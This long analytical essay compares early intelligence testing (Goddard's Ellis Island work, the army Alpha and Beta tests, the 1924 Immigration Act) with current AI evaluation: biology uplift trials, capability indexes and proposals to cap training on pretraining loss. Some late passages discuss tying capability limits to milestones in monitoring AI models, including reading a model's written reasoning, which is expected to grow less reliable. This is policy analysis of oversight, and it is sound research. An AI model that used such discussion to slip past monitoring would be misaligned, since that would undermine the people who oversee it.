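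The Survey lists 152 people: 35 Jews, 22 Hungarians, 50 Italians and 45 Russians, including a few children whom Goddard left out of the analysis. *Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924* (Snyderman and Herrnstein, 1983) gives a total of 178. The share of adults who scored as feeble-minded on the Binet scale ranged from 79% of the Italians to 87% of the Russians.

Goddard doubted this result, so he built an easier scale from only the questions that at least 75% of the immigrants had passed. One of the questions he dropped asked people to define common objects. Most gave a use, such as "something to eat on" for a table, but Goddard wanted more than that. About 40% still failed the easier scale. He found even this startling but argued that "it is never wise to discard a scientific result because of apparent absurdity".

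In this case he should have been more willing to discard it. The first scale was faulty for adults of any origin. Lewis Terman, who produced the Stanford-Binet test, estimated in 1916 that about half of the adults who scored as low-normal on his own test would have counted as feeble-minded on Goddard's. The second scale used the group's own answers, but Goddard had no outside evidence for choosing the 75% rule or for deciding how many failures made a person feeble-minded. Two years later his school tried to get some by looking for 50 of the immigrants. It found two and heard from three more. All five seemed to be doing well, though people who had settled successfully may have been easier to trace.

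Goddard's percentages were also widely misread as estimates for whole immigrant groups. In 1974 the psychologist Leon Kamin reported that Goddard had found 83% of "the Jews", 80% of "the Hungarians" and so on to be feeble-minded, and journalists and at least one textbook repeated the figures. Snyderman and Herrnstein point out that Kamin did not mention that Goddard's sample was selected. Goddard had written that he was not trying to estimate the percentage among immigrants in general, or even among the four groups.

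The selection makes a large difference. If Goddard's staff had set aside half of all arrivals as obviously intelligent, two in five of the remainder would be only one in five of all arrivals. But Goddard is partly to blame for the confusion, because he also wrote that the figures would need only a relatively small reduction to apply to all steerage passengers. Later accounts also tended to omit his view that poor surroundings were a likelier cause than heredity.

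Even one in five is 100 times the rate in Mullan's example. Either the doctors were missing nearly every feeble-minded immigrant or Goddard's test was counting ordinary people as feeble-minded, and the test's known faults make the second much more likely. The test had no legal force, but it apparently changed how doctors applied the law. According to The Survey, deportations for feeble-mindedness rose by about 350% in 1913 and 570% in 1914 compared with the previous five years, and the Vineland experiment had helped to persuade the doctors.

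### The literacy test

Congress adopted a strict pass-or-fail test of reading, rather than intelligence, for immigrants. The Immigration Act of 1917, passed over President Woodrow Wilson's veto, required immigrants over 16 to read 30 to 40 ordinary words in English or any other language. Some close relatives and people fleeing religious persecution were exempt. Anyone else who failed could not enter, and no doctor had to interpret the result.

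The literacy test was a nearly ideal measure of what the statute named, because inspectors found out whether people could read by having them read. Wilson objected to testing literacy because it depended on a person's opportunities rather than on character or fitness. Many supporters wanted fewer immigrants from southern and eastern Europe, where fewer people could read, and by that standard the test failed. Schooling had spread in those countries during the decades Congress spent debating the idea. In the year to June 1921, about 800,000 immigrants arrived, and inspectors turned away only about 1,450 for failing to read.

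### Alpha, Beta and the individual examination

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, psychologists led by Robert Yerkes offered to test its new army. They wrote two group tests. Army Alpha was a written test for men who could read English. Army Beta was for men who could not, and examiners gave the instructions mainly by mime. Beta had seven parts, each with a time limit of three minutes or less. The tasks included tracing mazes, counting cubes in a drawing and adding the missing piece to a picture.

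*Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs the army's testing system from the army's own reports. Most camps sorted the men by asking whether they could read a newspaper and write a letter home. Men who did very badly on Alpha were supposed to take Beta, and men who did very badly on Beta were supposed to take an individual test, such as the Stanford-Binet, with a psychologist. Between April 1918 and January 1919, 483,469 men took Beta. About 5% of all the men tested scored low enough to need individual testing, but some camps had too few psychologists to test them all.

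Very few men left the army because of the tests. Psychologists recommended the discharge of about 0.5% of the men tested, or nearly 8,000. They sent another 0.6% or so to labour units and a similar share to special training battalions. The army did not reject anyone on test scores alone. Some commanding officers used the ratings to spread strong and weak recruits evenly between units, and others ignored them.

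The army therefore used its tests much as Ellis Island did. The group test was a quick first screen, and a man who scored low was given a second test designed to give him a better chance. Even a fairly poor first test can be acceptable in this arrangement, because the later stages catch many of the cases where it wrongly flags someone, but they do nothing about the people it wrongly passes.

### Why half the draft fell below the line

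After the war, the psychologists converted the scores into mental ages. In the official report of 1921, the average for white draftees was about 13. If "moron" covered every adult with a mental age below 13, as Goddard's scheme implied, then 47.3% of them would have counted as morons or lower. The report concluded that feeble-mindedness, as psychologists then defined it, was much more common than anyone had supposed.

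The results depended almost entirely on how the cutoff was chosen. Goddard had tested residents of his school and found none with a mental age above 12, so he made 12 the upper limit of feeble-mindedness. But this finding did not show that everyone with a mental age of 12 or below belonged in an institution. To justify the cutoff, he would have needed to know how many ordinary adults also scored that low, and he had not tested a representative group of them.

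The army then tested recruits on an enormous scale. The average white draftee scored a mental age of 13, and because the cutoff for feeble-mindedness was just below that, nearly half of the white draft fell under it. The sensible conclusion was that the cutoff was useless for adults, since nearly half of these men had not needed institutional care before the war, and the same psychologists who produced the figure had recommended discharging only one man in 200.

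A second borrowed standard made average intelligence look shameful. Terman had put the mental age of a normal adult at 16, based largely on a small group of Californian businessmen and older high-school pupils. By that standard, a national average of 13 or 14 seemed to mean that the typical adult had the mind of a child, and popular writers said so. The journalist Walter Lippmann replied in *The New Republic* in 1922 that the average adult could not have less than average adult intelligence, any more than the average mile could be three-quarters of a mile long. If results from 1.7 million soldiers conflicted with a norm based largely on a few dozen Californians, the norm was more likely to be wrong.

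Lippmann's second and deeper complaint was that psychologists had not shown that their puzzles measured intelligence at all, let alone an inborn and fixed amount of it. He would let an army or a school use the tests to sort people for a particular purpose if the sorting worked, but he objected to treating that success as proof that the tests measured intelligence.

Several psychologists shared his doubts. William Bagley showed that men from states with more efficient schools had higher Alpha scores. Other critics noticed that the most common score on six of Alpha's eight parts was zero, a sign that the parts were too hard for many of the men taking them. Foreign-born soldiers who had lived in America for more than 20 years scored as well as native-born ones, while recent arrivals scored lower. The Princeton psychologist Carl Brigham argued in 1923 that this was because the quality of immigrants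 had declined, but it was at least as likely that 20 years in America had made people better at an American test. Edwin Boring, who had helped to run the army programme, thought that Brigham was probably wrong and that the country was not ready to legislate on such data. Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930.

### Did the tests shape the Immigration Act of 1924?

Congress passed the Immigration Act of 1924 a year after Brigham's book appeared. The act set each nationality's annual quota at 2% of the number of its people living in the United States in 1890. Most southern and eastern European immigrants had arrived after 1890, so using that year kept their quotas very small.

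Kamin argued in *The Science and Politics of I.Q.* (1974) that intelligence tests helped pass this law. He cited material that supporters of restriction had submitted to congressional committees, including tables from the army tests and praise for Brigham's book. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould went further in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), writing that the debates in Congress "continually invoke the army data".

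Snyderman and Herrnstein found that this was false. In more than 600 pages of floor debate, they found only one exchange about test results. A representative from Tennessee cited the army's findings on foreign-born recruits, and Emanuel Celler of New York answered with figures showing that states with more foreign-born residents did not have more mentally deficient draftees. None of the Act's 32 sections mentions intelligence, and Congress called none of the leading psychologists to testify.

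The committee records contain a little more evidence, but not much of it supports Kamin. One witness called Brigham's work the most important book ever written on the subject. Senator LeBaron Colt, the committee's chairman, thanked the witness for his copy and told him that Congress could not take the army results as "a real test". A 206-page report by Harry Laughlin, a campaigner for eugenics (the selective breeding of people), had six pages on intelligence, and no committee member commented on them.

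Neither side was neutral, since Kamin was a prominent critic of intelligence testing and Herrnstein a prominent defender. Snyderman and Herrnstein also admit that they did not search every page of the hearings, and the official record doesn't show what members of Congress had read in newspapers or discussed in private. The evidence is still clearly against Gould's claim about the debates, though test results may have made prejudice look more respectable, as some writers have suggested. Congress had plenty of other reasons to restrict immigration, including open racism and fear of cheap labour. It needed only a census table to act on them, and it did not use test scores.

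### Was Beta a sound test?

Gould also attacked Beta itself. He thought its pictures assumed familiarity with American life, since a man had to know that a phonograph needed a horn or that a tennis court needed a net. He described hurried, frightened men in bad conditions who could not understand what the examiners wanted, and he took the many zero scores as proof. When he gave the test to 53 Harvard students, most could not finish three of the parts in time. He concluded that it was ludicrous to believe Beta measured anything that deserved to be called intelligence.

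Warne and colleagues answer most of these points from the army's records. In one group of men who took Beta, an average of 5% scored zero on each part, and only 4% scored below 10 out of 118 on the whole test. They estimate that 60 to 65% of the men who took Beta were born in the United States. Examiners could add brief explanations in Russian, Italian and other languages. After trials, the psychologists deliberately shortened the time limits because the longer ones made the test too easy. Gould quoted an officer at Camp Hancock in Georgia who distrusted the scores, but he didn't tell readers that the camp's commander had also quoted 13 other officers, who took a more favourable view.

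Their best evidence is that Beta scores agreed closely with scores on other tests. The correlation was 0.81 with Alpha and 0.73 with the Stanford-Binet, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Scores also rose with army rank and with officers' ratings of how well men did their jobs. A test that most people did not understand would be very unlikely to produce such results.

Tests that agree with each other can still share a fault. The correlation between years of schooling and scores was about 0.65 for Alpha and 0.55 for Beta. Schooling may have raised the scores, or more intelligent men may have stayed longer at school, and the correlations alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Warne and colleagues also concede Gould's complaints that Beta's examiners did not explain the test's purpose, that some men took it sitting on the floor, and that camps differed so much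 in which men they sent to take it that comparisons between camps are unreliable.

Warne and colleagues have a much stronger case on the narrower question. A test's validity depends on how it is used. Beta was good enough to pick out men whom a psychologist should see, but not to rank nationalities, as Brigham tried to do.

### Do tests of dangerous knowledge predict harm?

AI companies face a similar problem with biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold, for example, concerns how much a model helps people who have basic technical training. The easiest evidence to collect is a model's score on biology questions, and by that measure models became dangerous some time ago. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But an exam cannot show whether a beginner using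 the same model could do anything in a laboratory. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, uses the term "predictive validity" for how well scores support claims about what will happen later or in real use.

Researchers have tried to measure it with uplift trials. They give some people access to AI and others only the internet, then compare how the two groups do on the same task. The task is a harmless substitute or a plan on paper.

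The early trials were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) lists a 2024 trial with 30 experts and two laboratory trials with eight and ten people. None found a significant benefit. In 2025, however, Anthropic had people write plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without AI, which was one reason the company applied its stricter ASL-3 protections to the model.

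Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found an even larger effect. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. But the AI models often did better alone than when a novice directed them, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

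The advantage nearly vanished when other researchers moved the comparison into a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that stood in for skills a weapon-maker might need. The models' safety filters were switched off, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

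Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, so this doesn't show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 47 specialists and 30 people with strong records of prediction, who expected somewhat lower rates of 12% and 27%. At the rates that actually occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

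There were also signs of a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is just below the bottom of the range that Zhang and colleagues found for written work, using many of the same models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift figures from such different designs, so this gap does not prove that exams exaggerate the danger. Accuracy on a question and success at a laboratory task are different quantities, and a fourfold gain in one does not correspond to any fixed gain in the other.

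Hong and colleagues suggest an explanation that Lippmann would have recognized. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, and other people use the scores to predict what a novice could do. A novice may not know what to ask, or may fail to notice that an answer is wrong. As with Goddard's cutoff at a mental age of twelve, a standard taken from one population is used to draw conclusions about another.

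For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and a colleague read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the AI often gave wrong advice, even on steps that involved no laboratory work. This explanation is less reassuring, because models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Part of the gap between exam and laboratory may therefore have come from weaknesses that developers have since fixed, and a repeat of the trial might find a much larger effect.

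A result like this therefore goes out of date quickly. A study of how well Army Alpha predicted a soldier's performance stayed useful for as long as the army used the test. Hong's participants finished in August 2025, and by the time the results appeared six months later, the leading companies had released newer models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which draws on the same trial, recommends running such studies every six months to check the benchmarks, and says the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff rather than money.

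Developers can run quicker trials, but these are less realistic. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the AI company ran before releasing the model. It compared plans that novices wrote using Beam with plans written using a competitor's model, Kimi K3, to test whether Beam would add to the help already available. The trial involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result, and Reflection treats it as one of several pieces of evidence.

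Trials are easier to interpret when the test is the real job. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a piece of AI training software run faster. Those using Anthropic's newer model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, but it tested work that AI developers actually do. Nobody can ethically run a trial in which participants make a real biological weapon, so the best available evidence on that risk will always come from substitute tasks.

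Companies have to decide anyway. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, which puts it over the company's first biological threshold. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the second threshold, which a model crosses if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Hong's trial cannot reduce that uncertainty much, because it tested beginners. Trials of how much AI helps experts are harder to design, and GovAI was still calling for the first pilots in 2026.

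## Do AI systems have one general ability that a law could measure?

An uplift trial tests one danger at a time, takes months, and is out of date almost as soon as it ends. Regulators could skip much of this work if AI systems had a single general ability. A model above some score would then probably be dangerous in many ways at once, and regulators could leave alone a model well below it. Models' scores on different tests are in fact correlated, even more strongly than people's are. Regulators can use this correlation to rank models roughly and measure how fast they are improving, but not to determine what a particular model can do, partly because a developer can improve one ability without the others.

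### The general factor in human test scores

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in classics also tended to do well in French, in mathematics and at telling musical notes apart. Psychologists have found the same pattern in almost every large set of mental tests since. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at completing visual patterns, although the two tasks seem to have little in common.

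Spearman put the pattern down to a general factor, which he called *g*. A simple way to estimate it is to look for the weighted total of the test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are k tests, and every pair of them has the same correlation r, that total accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If every pair of tests in a set of ten has a correlation of 0.4, the first principal component explains 4.6/10, or 46%, of the variance in scores. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would explain 10%. In sets of tests given to people, it usually explains 40 to 50%, and narrower abilities and random error account for the rest.

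The choice of tests matters very little, as long as they are varied. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues reported on 436 adults who had taken three different sets of tests, and the general factors from the three sets correlated at 0.99 or higher. IQ is usable in law largely because two competent test publishers will measure nearly the same thing.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes *g*. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same correlations between test scores would appear if people had many small, independent abilities and each test drew on a large, overlapping selection of them. A court doesn't have to settle the question, because it relies only on the correlations, which imply that someone with a very low score will probably have trouble with many tasks that were not on the test. But *g* accounts for less than half of the variation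 in scores, so it leaves a lot unknown about any one person. This helps explain why a diagnosis of intellectual disability also requires evidence about adaptive functioning.

### The same pattern across AI models

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. In 2023, David Ilić analyzed 1,232 language models from a public leaderboard and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in their scores. By the formula above, that implies an average correlation between benchmarks of a little over 0.8, about twice the human figure. Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac then examined 591 models on 12 tests, chosen to match abilities that psychologists measure in people, and again found a strong general factor.

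Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) got a similar result from a smaller and more varied collection of public models. One dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation, and three together accounted for about 97%. The main dissent comes from Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023), who studied 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, described the results better than one. With 29 models, though, three closely related factors are hard to distinguish from one.

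The large samples are also weaker evidence than they look. Many models on public leaderboards are lightly modified copies of a few originals, so 1,232 models provide much less independent evidence than 1,232 unrelated people would.

A more serious objection is that scale could produce the whole pattern. If a psychologist tested a group of people aged four to forty, almost every score would rise with age, and the tests would show a huge general factor that mostly reflected growing up. AI models differ in size and training data far more than adults differ in anything comparable. Suppose skill at mathematics and skill at translation each correlate at 0.9 with the amount of training a model received and are otherwise unrelated. The two skills will then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, even though skill at one would not predict skill at the other among models with equal training.

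Ilić found a correlation of only 0.49 between a model's size and its score on the general factor, so size explains about a quarter of the variation (0.49² = 0.24). But size is a poor measure of how much training a model has had. A small model trained on a lot of data can outperform a large one trained on little, and leaderboards in 2023 included many of both kinds.

Developers' priorities could have the same effect. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, raised this possibility in 2025 in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. A company that wants to sell a general assistant works on mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, so its new models improve at all three whether or not the skills help each other. "Claudiness" is the next most important dimension he found after general capability, and it mainly separated Anthropic's Claude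 models from the rest.

The cause of the correlations between test scores matters more for AI law than for the law on people. By training a small model mostly on chemistry, a developer can make a system that is very good at chemistry and bad at most other things, which no parent could do with a child. If the correlations come from developers' habits, they will last only as long as the habits do, and a law that gave developers a reason to keep their systems' general scores down would encourage them to change those habits.

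### Putting models on one scale

The most developed attempt at a general score is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, which Epoch AI describes as many benchmarks combined into a single scale. It solves a practical problem. Old models took old benchmarks, new models take new ones, and few models have taken both, so a plain average would be meaningless. Epoch instead estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark together, using a method that psychologists developed for human exams:

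expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models that never took the same benchmark can be placed on the same scale if a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading models gain about 0.6 units of capability a year on the scale of this formula, which is also about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The same year of progress can look much larger on one benchmark than on another. It would raise a model's score from 50% to 65% on a benchmark where a is 1, and from 50% to 86% on one where a is 3.

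Epoch rescales its scores for the published index to make them easier to read, originally by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The results look like IQ scores, but they are not based on a norm group, so 100 is not the average and 15 points is not a standard deviation. A score of 150 for GPT-5 is not comparable to a person's IQ of 150.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives recent general scores from Epoch AI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Epoch's separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, Astra led in mathematics with 170, but Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the software advantage in most generations of Claude, although in mathematics two recent models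 scored within a point of their general score.

Gaps of three or four points are small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out 14 months apart. Among leading general-purpose models, one number captures most of the difference between an old model and a new one, but rather little of the difference between two new ones. A law could use that number to distinguish this year's models from those of two years ago. But if the question were whether Astra or Fable 5.1 was over a threshold, two reasonable choices of benchmarks could give opposite answers.

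### A definition of AGI built on human test theory

Epoch's index compares models only with one another. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and many co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, tried to compare models with people. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that underlies many modern intelligence tests.

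The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence comes from decades of work on correlations between tests. Raymond Cattell separated the ability to solve unfamiliar problems from accumulated knowledge, and his student John Horn added further broad abilities. In 1993 John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and arranged the results in three levels, with general intelligence (*g*) at the top, a handful of broad abilities below it and many narrow ones at the bottom. Horn did not believe in *g*, so the theory's founders disagreed about whether there was one general ability to measure.

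Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad areas and gave each ten points out of 100. A model gets all ten points in an area if it does as well as a well-educated adult across that area's tasks. They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Area | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
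| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind while using it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
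| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, sound and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 is more than a year old and several generations behind, so its score of 57% is no guide to current models. Its scores on separate abilities are more interesting than the total. It matched an educated adult in mathematics and writing but scored zero for storing new memories, because it started each conversation with only the information its training or its user had supplied. No healthy person would get full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories.

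Adding up such different scores makes it hard to set a sensible threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage, which would leave it with something like amnesia. They also describe how developers hide gaps, for instance by letting a model reread an enormous amount of text instead of remembering it. Equal weights are convenient, but nothing in the human data supports them for this purpose. If a legislature had set its threshold at 60%, GPT-5 could have crossed it through better hearing, which is irrelevant to most of the dangers that worry legislators.

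The ceiling in each area is a further problem. A model that barely matches an educated adult at mathematics scores ten, as does one that can solve problems no mathematician has solved. This is reasonable in a definition of *human-level* ability, but AI policies are mostly concerned with abilities far above the ordinary adult's in a few fields, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software. A model could acquire those abilities without changing its total score.

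### Why a human test means less for a machine

An IQ test takes less than an hour because it uses a small sample of tasks to represent a much larger set. Completing a pattern of shapes matters little in itself, but psychologists test recruits on it because people who can do it usually learn other things quickly too. That inference depends on correlations measured in people, so it can fail for an AI system that acquired its abilities differently.

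AI abilities have arrived in an order that would be very strange in a person. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no program could hold an ordinary conversation. In 2023 GPT-4 did well on the American bar exam but still miscounted the letters in common words. We can safely infer from a lawyer's exam result that the lawyer can count, but the same inference would have been wrong for GPT-4. Similarly, o3 beat most experts on the virology questions without the years of laboratory work that come with a high score in an expert.

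This is compatible with the strong general factor in the leaderboard studies, which compare models with each other. Those studies found that a model that outperforms others on one task usually outperforms them on other tasks too. They did not find that models acquire abilities in the same order as humans, or that a model's general score corresponds to any human level. Epoch notes that its index reflects how hard tasks are for AI systems on average, not for people. So a general score can be quite good evidence that one model is stronger than another, but the statement that a model is "as intelligent as a typical graduate" has no clear meaning.

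A general score is also little help in predicting which abilities will come next. If every model that scored 150 had the same dangerous ability, a regulator could be wary of the next model to reach 150. But to set the threshold in advance, the regulator would have to know that the danger began at 150 before any model scored that high, and a scale built from existing models' scores does not provide that information.

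### OpenAI's proposal to limit prediction error

OpenAI has nonetheless proposed something close to an IQ cutoff for AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should adopt perplexity as a shared metric and use it to inform common safety standards. He published OpenAI's previously secret figures to start the effort.

A language model's first and longest stage of training, pretraining, consists of predicting the next token in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to the fourth, then does the same for every other token and averages the results:

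loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the sum; at 0.5, it would add 0.69. The average over all tokens is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which would be zero for a perfect predictor. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

The argument for treating prediction loss as a measure of intelligence is that a model has to know a lot to predict well. To predict the last line of a worked sum, it must in effect do the sum. Pachocki describes AI development as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Loss also avoids some faults of ordinary benchmarks, because it has no 100% ceiling and nobody has to choose which skills to include.

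OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

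A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token an average probability of 37% (a geometric mean). A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%, and a loss of 0.69, in the middle of Pachocki's window, corresponds to 50%. Reaching 50% does not mark any special change in a model's abilities. Pachocki chose the window by extrapolating from recent progress, so it has a weaker basis than even the IQ cutoff of 70, which marks a known position in a known population.

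A large change in ability can produce only a small change in loss. Suppose that one token in 100 depends on difficult reasoning, and a new model raises the probability it assigns to the correct token in those cases from 5% to 80%. The average loss falls by 0.01 × ln(0.80/0.05), or about 0.028. A different model could achieve the same fall with little improvement in reasoning, by giving every correct token a probability about 3% higher than before.

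The recent pace of change makes the question more urgent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits a trend to OpenAI's published figures, excluding its internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the acceleration may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small.

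Pachocki proposes that developers respond with "common limits", in a passage quoted in full in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would commit to not crossing a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. Developers can now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, a method he expects to become less reliable, and his example of a milestone is a successor to it. He bases the limits on "perplexity and other measurements", so loss would not necessarily be the only criterion, and he has not said where the first limit should be.

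Tying the limit to monitoring is sensible because the consequence would end once developers had solved a stated problem, whereas a fixed cutoff for people has the same consequence for as long as it stays in the statute. But somebody would have to judge whether developers had solved the problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone yet knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

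### Limits relative to people

Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, put the idea in broader terms. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Altman and Brockman reason that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was vastly beyond their understanding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow.

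A limit of this kind needs a scale that compares AI with people, and pretraining loss is unusually bad for this. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people play a game of predicting the next token of ordinary web text. They did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, a 2020 model that could not reliably multiply three-digit numbers. By this measure, AI had passed people by 2020, with a model far too weak to threaten human control. Loss can show that a new model predicts text better than the last one, but not how far either is above or below a person at anything people care about.

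Hendrycks and colleagues' scale compares AI systems with people, but it stops at the level of an educated adult, which is where Altman and Brockman's limits would begin. Applying those limits would require measuring ability above the human range, where there are no human scores to calibrate a test. IQ tests have the same problem near the top of their range. A norm group of about 2,000 people contains two or three with scores above 145, so publishers have almost no data for calibrating higher scores.

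### Equal loss and unequal ability

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the disclosure, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, and calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

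He supports this with OpenAI's own models. Anthropic keeps an internal version of Epoch's index, which adds its private benchmarks to the public data. *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes on the organisation, explains that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's published ones. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan sets against loss:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal index |
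|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart on this index. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year before Claude Mythos Preview, so 22 points is roughly a year and a half of progress. Kaplan found a smaller gap of the same kind among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

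A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have made both kinds of mistake, stopping GPT-4.5 and letting through o3, the stronger model by 12 points. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum ability but not its maximum. He also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous way to make a model capable.

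His figures also have a weakness, because Anthropic built the index, many of its benchmarks are private, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact scores. Few people who have used GPT-4o and o3 on a hard mathematical problem would call them equally able. Lorica (2026) accepts the same comparison in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* but still thinks loss has held up remarkably well as a measure, while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

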